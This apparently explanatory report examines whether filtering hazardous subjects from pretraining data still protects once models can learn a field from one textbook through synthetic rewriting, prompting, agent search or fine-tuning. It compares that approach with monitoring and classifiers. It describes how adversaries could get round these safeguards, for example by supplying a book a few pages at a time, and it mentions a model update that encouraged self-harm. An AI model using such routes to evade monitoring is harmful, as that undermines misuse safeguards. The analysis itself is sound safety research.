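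A textbook is particularly poor training material in this respect because its author tries not to repeat things. An established subject such as linear algebra also has lecture notes, forum discussions and programs that present the same ideas in other ways, but a new area of mathematics might have only a couple of textbooks. Earlier projects that adapted a model to a whole field, such as medicine or law, used at least 14.9 billion tokens of text, over 10,000 times as much as Yang, Band and colleagues had.

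Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, found much the same with single paragraphs. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on one passage at a time, then asked it questions about that passage without including the text in the prompt. Accuracy rose only from 32.7 to 33.5 per cent, even though the model easily understood the passages when they were in the prompt.

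### Rewriting the book

Yang, Band and colleagues then used a method called EntiGraph, in which a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, writes more training text. GPT-4 Turbo first lists the important people, places and concepts in each document. It then takes them two or three at a time and writes about how they relate according to the document. With a linear algebra textbook, it might write one page on how vectors relate to linear spaces and another on how both relate to a particular way of factoring a matrix.

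This produced 455 million tokens. After training on them, Llama 3 answered 56.2 per cent of the questions correctly without seeing the documents. The model without this training scored 60.4 per cent when a search system found relevant passages and put them in the prompt. The training gave 80 per cent of the benefit of access to the documents. Training on repeated paraphrases of the documents helped much less. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which also presents the method, finds that the value of further paraphrases falls quickly.

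The comparison with search makes the result look a little better than it is, because a small model doesn't make full use of what it finds. GPT-4 scored 86.1 per cent with the right document in the prompt.

Rewriting the documents adds no new facts, so the researchers built a simple mathematical model to explain why it helps. In this model, a text mentions a number of concepts and directly states relations between some pairs of them. A language model trained on the text memorises only those pairs. The rewriter picks two concepts at random and looks for a chain of stated relations linking them. If it finds one, it writes out the connections, and the language model can memorise those as well.

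Suppose that a book has 1,000 concepts and directly relates each one to two others on average. It then states about 2,000 of the 999,000 possible relations, counting each direction separately, or 0.2 per cent. If each concept has λ stated relations on average, the share that the writer can eventually reach is about

(1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1))

For λ = 2, ρ is about 0.20 and the share is about 63 per cent. Progress is fast at first, slows as the writer picks more pairs it has already covered, and stops when nothing more follows from the book. A curve of this shape fits the measured accuracy well. The model assumes the writer always finds the connection if there is one. A writer that misunderstood the book would teach less, or teach mistakes.

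*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes a method that lets the model decide how to study. The model reads a document and proposes ways to learn it, such as putting events on a timeline, drawing analogies or testing itself. It then applies each of these to the document, and the results become training text. The table compares this method with the others.

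| Method and test | Before training | Trained on the original text | Trained on rewritten text | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph, articles and short books | 39.5% | under 39.5% | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| Active Reading, obscure facts in Wikipedia | 7.4% | 15.9% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Active Reading, company financial reports | 6.0% | 10.5% | 26.8% | 44.4% |
| Self-adapting model, single passages | 32.7% | 33.5% | 47.0% | not reported |

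On obscure facts, the trained model did as well from memory as the original model did when given the articles. But a larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 90.6 per cent when given the articles, so they contained enough information for a much higher score than the trained model achieved.

The variety of the synthetic text seems to matter more than how many of the answers it contains. The researchers found most of the answers in a sample of the text, whichever method had produced it. A method that wrote only questions and answers covered the most answers, but its output was more repetitive than Active Reading's, and models trained on it scored only 47.9 per cent. The model also learned slightly more from study material it had written itself than from material written by the 70-billion-parameter model, so Active Reading doesn't depend on a stronger teacher.

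Models learn a few thousand articles more easily than millions. When the researchers added 16 times as many other articles to the training data, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. A higher learning rate and more ordinary pretraining text restored it in their tests. But a model trained on rewritten versions of all of Wikipedia answered only 23.5 per cent of a similar set of questions, up from 7.3 per cent. Its scores also fell on some unrelated tasks, from 54.4 to 48.6 per cent on school mathematics problems and from 48.0 to 39.4 per cent on short programming exercises.

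### How much rewriting one book takes

EntiGraph generated 350 synthetic tokens for every token of source text, and the model trained on them twice, for a total of 700 training tokens per source token. At the same rate, a textbook of 133,000 tokens would need 47 million synthetic tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on them twice would take about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. The most expensive recovery in the protein experiments took more computation than that and cost under $80 in computing time. Generating the synthetic text for the textbook would be an additional expense.

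The figure for Active Reading is rougher because Lin and colleagues count articles instead of source tokens. They generated a trillion tokens from all 6 million Wikipedia articles, or about 170,000 tokens per article. For the obscure facts, they generated 4 billion words from about 0.1 per cent of Wikipedia, or roughly 900,000 tokens per article. If articles average 1,000 tokens, the ratios are about 170 and 900 synthetic tokens per source token.

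Better-chosen notes might reduce these ratios a great deal. Zweiger and colleagues built a system called SEAL, which trains a model to write notes that it can learn from. The model wrote five sets of notes on each of 50 passages, listing things the passage implied. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy on each set, tested the copies, and trained the original model to write notes more like the best set. After two rounds, its notes were slightly more useful than those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

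When SEAL learned 200 passages together from five lists of implications for each, it answered 43.8 per cent of the questions correctly. Five lists are probably only several times as long as the passage, so SEAL used far less synthetic text than EntiGraph. But its gain was also smaller, at 11 points compared with 17, and the passages were short and the questions simple.

SEAL also gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. Testing one set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds, which would make the method slow for a whole book. Two later studies try related methods. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) has the model choose its own format for the notes, and *SIEVE* (2026) splits the Kalamang material into single grammar rules, groups of words and example sentences before training on it.

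In all of these methods, a model must understand the text in its prompt to write anything useful about it. The rewriting moves that understanding into the parameters. The methods therefore need little source text but a lot of computation, like the ensembles and repeated passes in the Slowrun. Lin and colleagues suggest that developers could one day rewrite their training data this way by default. A developer that did this with a filtered corpus would also rewrite the hazardous documents that the filter had missed.

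### Doing the exercises

Remembering that a reaction needs a catalyst is much easier than planning a synthesis. None of these experiments tests whether a model can study a textbook on an unfamiliar subject and then do the exercises without the book, so the evidence on skill is indirect.

Results on financial reports suggest that training with Active Reading transferred facts better than the ability to work with them. On questions that require only a piece of information, the trained model scored 66.2 per cent from memory, which is 78 per cent of what the untrained model scored with the documents in the prompt. On the full set of questions, which includes logical and numerical reasoning, the trained model reached only 60 per cent of the untrained model's score with the documents.

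*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a wider test that supplies the material in the prompt. Experts wrote 500 bodies of unfamiliar material, including the laws of an invented country, a new programming language and the manual for a fictional drone fleet, along with 1,899 tasks that depend on it. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks. With it, ten leading models solved 17.2 per cent on average, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent.

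These scores are low partly because the marking is strict. Each task has 16.6 requirements on average, and a solution fails if it misses any of them. If GPT-5.1 had met each requirement independently with a probability of 92 per cent, it would have solved about 25 per cent of the tasks, close to its actual result. Failures probably cluster in the harder tasks, so the true share of requirements it met is likely below 92 per cent. In one task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use a drone command that didn't exist, but left out the mandatory request for airspace and met only two of four requirements.

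The results also depend on the kind of task. Every model solved more than 29 per cent of the tasks on applying written laws and regulations. Most models solved fewer than 15 per cent of the tasks on new mathematical systems, which are closest to a difficult textbook. The models did worst when they had to work out a rule from data or a simulated environment, solving an average of 11.8 per cent of those tasks. Success rates also fell as the material got longer, and the average input was only about 10,400 tokens, less than a tenth of the length of a textbook.

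All ten models date from 2025, and later ones may do much better. RosettaBench's *LLM Benchmark 2026* (2026), one person's project, sets programming problems in languages with invented vocabularies, and the best of its 16 models scored 88 per cent. But the languages are versions of Python with different words, so a model that can already write Python has little to learn. Even so, the most common failure for 14 of the 16 models was reverting to ordinary Python.

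Another experiment by Zweiger and colleagues gives one small example of training that builds a skill from very little material. It used visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. With the examples in the prompt, a model with 1 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles. The researchers then had the model choose how to train on altered copies of the examples, such as rotated or mirrored versions. At first, 20 per cent of its choices led to a correct solution, and after reinforcement learning 72.5 per cent did. However, there were only eight test puzzles, and the researchers had picked ones they knew this kind of training could solve.

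The best comparison for a whole subject is still the mathematics experiment by Kim and colleagues, which used the equivalent of about 30,000 textbooks. The experiment doesn't show how little text would be enough, because they didn't look for the minimum or rewrite the text.

### The library behind the book

A model that learns a subject from one book has already been trained on a large amount of other text. Llama 3 had trained on about 15 trillion tokens before it learned the 265 articles and short books. Dou and colleagues make a similar point about their test, which supplies new knowledge but relies on the model's existing ability to reason. BabyLM models, which are trained on no more words than a child hears, cannot reliably learn from a prompt.

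The Kalamang experiments show how much earlier training can contribute. Aycock and colleagues took an existing translation model with 1.3 billion parameters and fine-tuned it for about an hour on the roughly 1,200 sentence pairs in the grammar book. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini given the whole book. The model had already learned to translate, so it only had to learn the new language. Further training on its own translations raised its score by 3 points for translation into English, which it could already produce well, and lowered it by 2 points for translation into Kalamang.

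In some of the experiments, the models' pretraining data had already included the text used to teach them. Lin and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because every mainstream model has trained on its articles several times. Their method may therefore have strengthened weak recall of old facts as well as taught new ones. Yang, Band and colleagues chose more obscure texts, but GPT-4 could still answer 51.3 per cent of the questions without being given the texts.

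No one knows how much a model could learn from a book if its training data had nothing else on the subject. To find out, researchers would have to train models on the same book after varying their earlier training data. *Deep Ignorance* comes closest with its fine-tuning experiment, but it trained the filtered models on unaltered papers, which is the method that works worst.

A developer can filter out other writing on a subject as well as the book itself. A model that knows little virology would probably write poor notes on a virology textbook, because it couldn't explain what the author takes for granted. That would limit methods such as Active Reading and SEAL, in which the model writes its own notes. It would limit EntiGraph less, because a different model writes the notes, and that model may have been trained on the filtered material.

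## What exclusion could still do if one textbook were enough

Suppose a model can master a subject from a single textbook, and its developer has kept a hazardous subject out of its training data. Anyone with the right book could still teach the model that subject. Exclusion would still mean that they have to find the book, and if the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer would have a chance to notice them giving it to the model.

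### How the book could reach the model

The filter might miss a book, and a single miss would be enough for exclusion to fail. Suppose the corpus contains 100 hazardous textbooks and the filter's misses are independent. At 98 per cent recall, the chance that at least one book survives is 87 per cent. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent requires 99.99 per cent recall.

Shorter passages could also teach such a model a lot. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which learned some basic French from occasional snippets in its English training documents.

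A book is easier to find than a forum post because it has a title and an author. A developer can search the corpus for copies of known works, and can also test the finished model on the subject before releasing it. But if the model does too well on the test, the developer may have to pretrain it again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists high costs, errors and slow feedback among the difficulties of experimenting with pretraining data.

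A user could also paste the book into the prompt. Exclusion doesn't stop the model from using it, as *Deep Ignorance* showed with abstracts of scientific papers. But the user has to obtain the book and send about 133,000 tokens of it to the developer's servers. A textbook on pathogens should be easier for a classifier to recognise than a short, innocently worded question, which is all the user of an unfiltered model would need to send.

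An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with tools such as web search, could find the book without the user's help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, says that online retrieval limits what any safeguard applied during training can guarantee. A developer that runs the search tool can still block websites, scan the retrieved pages and log the searches.

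*Deep Ignorance* suggests that if a search tool can find the material, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model probably adds little. This argument works well for a model that only looks things up, but a model that masters the textbook adds much more, because it can spare the user months of study and then help apply what the book teaches.

Finally, someone could fine-tune a released model on the book. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing time, if the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model. Collecting that text is the greater expense, but if one textbook were enough, it would cost only the price of the book. Glarou and Jaggi tested a suppression method that made their largest model need about 20 times as much text to recover, but 20 textbooks aren't hard to collect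 either.

### The case for obsolescence

The forum post *On excluding dangerous information from training* was an early argument for excluding subjects such as hacking, based partly on models' poor sample efficiency. It acknowledges that agents able to learn in context, or to keep learning after release, could get around the exclusion, and claims only that exclusion would provide more time. That time would run out once a model could learn a subject from one textbook.

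Jerry Wei of Anthropic also expects filtering to become less useful as models do more of their own research with tools. A commenter who tried to reconstruct Wei's reasoning imagined a perfect filter that removes all the dangerous knowledge, does no damage to other subjects and works at any scale. Even then, an agent could look up what was missing. To prevent this, the developer would have to train the model not to help with weapons, or monitor it while it works. If these safeguards work when the model has just read the dangerous material, they should also work when it learned the material in training, so the developer could leave out the filter without losing any protection.

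Exclusion also has drawbacks that monitoring avoids. After a new kind of attack, a developer can retrain a small monitoring classifier without changing the model, but removing a subject from the training data requires another pretraining run. A filter strict enough to work may also take useful science away from every user. One commenter on the early forum post objected that a model with no knowledge of computer security would write insecure code. The post's author answered that programmers need to know about common mistakes, which could stay in the corpus, but not about the techniques for exploiting them.

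A sufficiently capable model might not even need the textbook. People worked out existing weapons technologies from more basic science, so in principle a model could too.

### Why a second barrier could still help

Exclusion could still help when other safeguards fail or are missing, as they sometimes are. The argument for obsolescence assumes that those safeguards work reliably. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that lasted 11 months. Nobody can switch off exclusion by accident in this way. If the model had lacked knowledge of bioweapons, a contractor who wanted to misuse it would have had to supply that knowledge or get the model to find it.

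One safeguard can also work where another fails. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening when its external classifiers were disabled. Versions with the full production safeguards refused them consistently. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request even without the classifiers.

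If monitoring misses one dangerous attempt in 1,000, and exclusion defeats or exposes 90% of the missed attempts, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. This assumes the two safeguards fail independently, which is optimistic. Someone who can hide a question from a classifier may also be able to hide a book, perhaps by giving the model a few pages at a time.

Rathi and Radford argue that exclusion makes monitoring more effective. A model that doesn't already know a procedure has to reason at length to work it out, which gives a classifier much more to examine than the few lines in which a model could state a procedure it knows. A user who disguised the original request would then have to keep its purpose hidden through many pages of work.

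This advantage depends on models continuing to reason in text that the developer can read. It would also shrink as models became better learners, because a model that had just mastered a textbook might need little further reasoning. A model fine-tuned on the book could answer from memory.

Another worry is that a model trained without material on a danger can't recognise it and so won't refuse to help. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their medical models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

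They suggest that the first model only has to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones, which is easier than judging whether a familiar subject is harmful. They didn't test prompts containing a textbook that explains the unfamiliar words.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models lack the safeguards that would replace exclusion, so for them the argument that exclusion would become obsolete fails at an earlier step. Casper and colleagues point out that users can remove any external classifier, and that a developer can't monitor or recall copies. When an update to GPT-4o encouraged self-harm in April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't have done the same for copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

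*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) considers data curation one of the strongest protections available for open-weight models, because nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never learned. But somebody can still teach the model that ability, and if one textbook were enough, the training would be short and the developer wouldn't see it. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (AI Security Institute, 2026) notes that developers have sometimes used filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. Filtering would be a much weaker justification if the model could learn the missing material from one textbook.

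The remaining protection would depend mainly on how hard the book was to get. An unfiltered model makes what it has learned available to everyone who downloads it, including people who wouldn't know which book to look for, while a filtered model helps only those who can find the text. Exclusion would delay an attacker by a few days if a bookshop sold the book, but could still delay them for years if the only copies were in a restricted archive.

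Maiwald and colleagues recommend controlling access to dangerous data or to the models themselves. They found it encouraging that their protein models needed sequences from a particular family of viruses to perform well on it, and couldn't easily generalise from other families. A model that could infer one subject from related ones would also weaken this protection.

### Throwing away more text

Greater sample efficiency would also make some stricter kinds of exclusion practical. A model that can learn chemistry from one textbook would still learn it if developers removed most of the chemistry from its corpus.

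Suppose the corpus contains 1,000 textbooks' worth of ordinary chemistry and 100 textbooks' worth on chemical weapons, and the model needs n textbooks' worth to learn either subject. The developer wants to keep enough chemistry for the model to learn it, but no more than a hundredth of the weapons text the model would need. The filter must then keep at least n/1,000 of the chemistry and at most n/10,000 of the weapons text.

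| Textbooks needed per subject (n) | Chemistry the filter must keep | Weapons text it may keep |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | at least 5% | at most 0.5% |
| 10 | at least 1% | at most 0.1% |
| 1 | at least 0.1% | at most 0.01% |

In every row, the filter has to keep ten times as large a share of the chemistry as of the weapons text. As models improve, the developer can lower the threshold for removal without making the filter better at telling the subjects apart. This assumes that n falls equally for both subjects and that weapons text nearly always looks more suspicious than the plainest chemistry. No threshold would catch a weapons manual that looked exactly like a school textbook. The model would also lose rare facts that appeared only in the discarded chemistry.

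### Approving every document

A developer could go further and admit only documents that a reviewer has approved. The reviewer would reject anything whose contents were unclear, whereas a filter lets through whatever it fails to recognise as dangerous.

This would require a small corpus. A billion tokens is about 7,500 textbooks, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion tokens.

The costs in the table are rough calculations from assumed prices, not published estimates. The first price is based on the filtering run for *Deep Ignorance*, which took 1.5 days on 80 graphics processors. At $4 an hour for each processor, that comes to about 2 cents per million tokens. The second is a round figure for a capable language model. The third assumes a person who reads 250 words a minute and earns $50 an hour.

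| Reviewer | Price per million tokens | 1 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list and small classifier | $0.02 | $20 | $300,000 |
| Capable language model | $1 | $1,000 | $15 million |
| Person | $2,500 | $2.5 million | $37.5 billion |

A large developer could probably afford to have a language model read either corpus, but only the smaller one is small enough for people to read. Reading a billion tokens would take 25 people about a year, and reading 15 trillion in the same time would take 375,000 people. For $100,000, the developer could also have a language model read the smaller corpus a hundred separate times, and could reject any document flagged as possibly hazardous in any reading.

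Reviewers would still make mistakes, and the model might work out part of the excluded subject from approved books. But a developer that knew everything in the corpus could at least say which books the model had learned from.

A cheaper compromise would require approval only for documents that a keyword list flags. The list in *Deep Ignorance* flagged 8.42 per cent of web documents. If those were of average length, a language model could review the flagged part of a 15-trillion-token corpus for about $1.3 million. That would remove more of the false alarms, but it would miss dangerous documents that contain none of the keywords.

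### The pressure to keep everything

A developer that limits itself to a billion approved tokens gives up the rest of the web, and evidence from May 2026 suggests that this could be a lot to give up. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* tested whether the usual filters for low-quality text still help when computation is plentiful. The researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five filters to it separately. The loosest kept about half the text and the strictest kept 2 per cent. They then trained models of several sizes on each version, with up to hundreds of passes over the text, and measured the loss on three cleaner collections.

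Small models did better when trained on filtered text. After enough training, however, models with at least 330 million parameters had a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions. The largest model compared, with a billion parameters, had the lowest loss.

The researchers then deliberately added junk. Random strings of letters hurt small models, but the harm shrank as the models grew. Web pages with their words in random order even helped. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with them than without them, except when there was eight times as much scrambled text as original sample. In that case, the model was still improving when training stopped. The researchers suggest that a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still shows that "France" and "Paris" are related.

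With larger samples, models needed more training before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens and about ten passes over a sample of 10 billion. The researchers extrapolate that a developer would need about 10³⁰ operations before the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens did better than a commonly used filtered version. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs and ten times what one forecast expects by 2030. The extrapolation reaches far beyond the experiments and covers only one of the filters, so developers have no immediate reason to stop filtering for quality.

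The result doesn't show that hazard filtering is futile. A quality filter removes text that seems to teach too little, so it becomes counterproductive if the model can learn from that text after all, whereas a hazard filter removes text because the model could learn from it. Dangerous subjects also make up a tiny share of the web, so removing them should hardly affect a model's average loss, although mistakenly removing a lot of ordinary biology would do more damage.

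But the experiment is bad news for hazard filtering in another way. If models can learn from scrambled web pages, they may also be able to learn from a badly scanned or machine-translated copy of a hazardous book. Quality filters probably remove many such copies now. A developer that stopped using the strictest of the five filters would train on nearly 50 times as much text. If hazardous material made up as large a share of the restored text as of the rest, a hazard filter that previously needed to catch 98 per cent of it would need to catch about 99.96 per cent to let through the same amount.

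False text might be a different matter. The researchers expect that a model would learn the wrong capital of France if enough documents stated it. But among the web pages they found related to exam questions in four subjects, pages that supported the correct answer were, on average, at least ten times as common as pages that contradicted it.

### One model for the public and another for specialists

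Some people need the excluded knowledge for legitimate work. Kyle O'Brien proposes that developers pretrain one model on filtered text and then split it into two versions. The first would receive the usual training as an assistant and serve more than 99 per cent of users. O'Brien suggests this version might be useful up to about the level of a first-year doctoral student. The second version would continue pretraining on the removed text and other sensitive material, and only registered users such as biologists could use it.

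Developers currently offer one capable model and block some requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology requests it blocks by about 85 per cent because so many of the blocks were false alarms. Anthropic still bars work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. O'Brien's second model could help legitimate researchers in those fields if the developer can identify them.

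Splitting a model late in training takes much less computation than pretraining each version from scratch. Roland and colleagues needed five times the computation of a single run to train separate filtered models for five combinations of subjects. When they instead trained a shared model and fine-tuned copies of it, they needed no more than for a single run. However, someone still has to keep each copy running, which is wasteful if few people use it.

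They also tried adapters, small sets of extra parameters attached to one shared model. One adapter at a time worked nearly as well as a separate filtered model, but performance generally got worse when several were active together. The modules they built into the network during pretraining didn't have this problem.

If one textbook were enough, the second version would cost almost nothing. The developer could fine-tune a copy on the book, or keep a single filtered model and add the book to the prompt when an approved scientist uses it. *Deep Ignorance* suggests something similar, a database of sensitive knowledge that only trusted users' models can consult. If the hazardous knowledge is kept outside the model, a thief who copied the model's parameters wouldn't get it, whereas they could take a built-in module along with the rest of the model.

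However, an adversary could teach the filtered model just as easily. Rathi and Radford expect that a developer could restore the removed knowledge fairly efficiently, while an adversary would still need considerable resources. That difference would largely disappear if one book were enough to teach the material. The developer of a closed model would still have an advantage, because an outsider would need both the book and the model's parameters. If the company let customers fine-tune the model through its service, it could inspect the text they uploaded. The parameters of an open-weight model are already public, so an adversary would need only the book.
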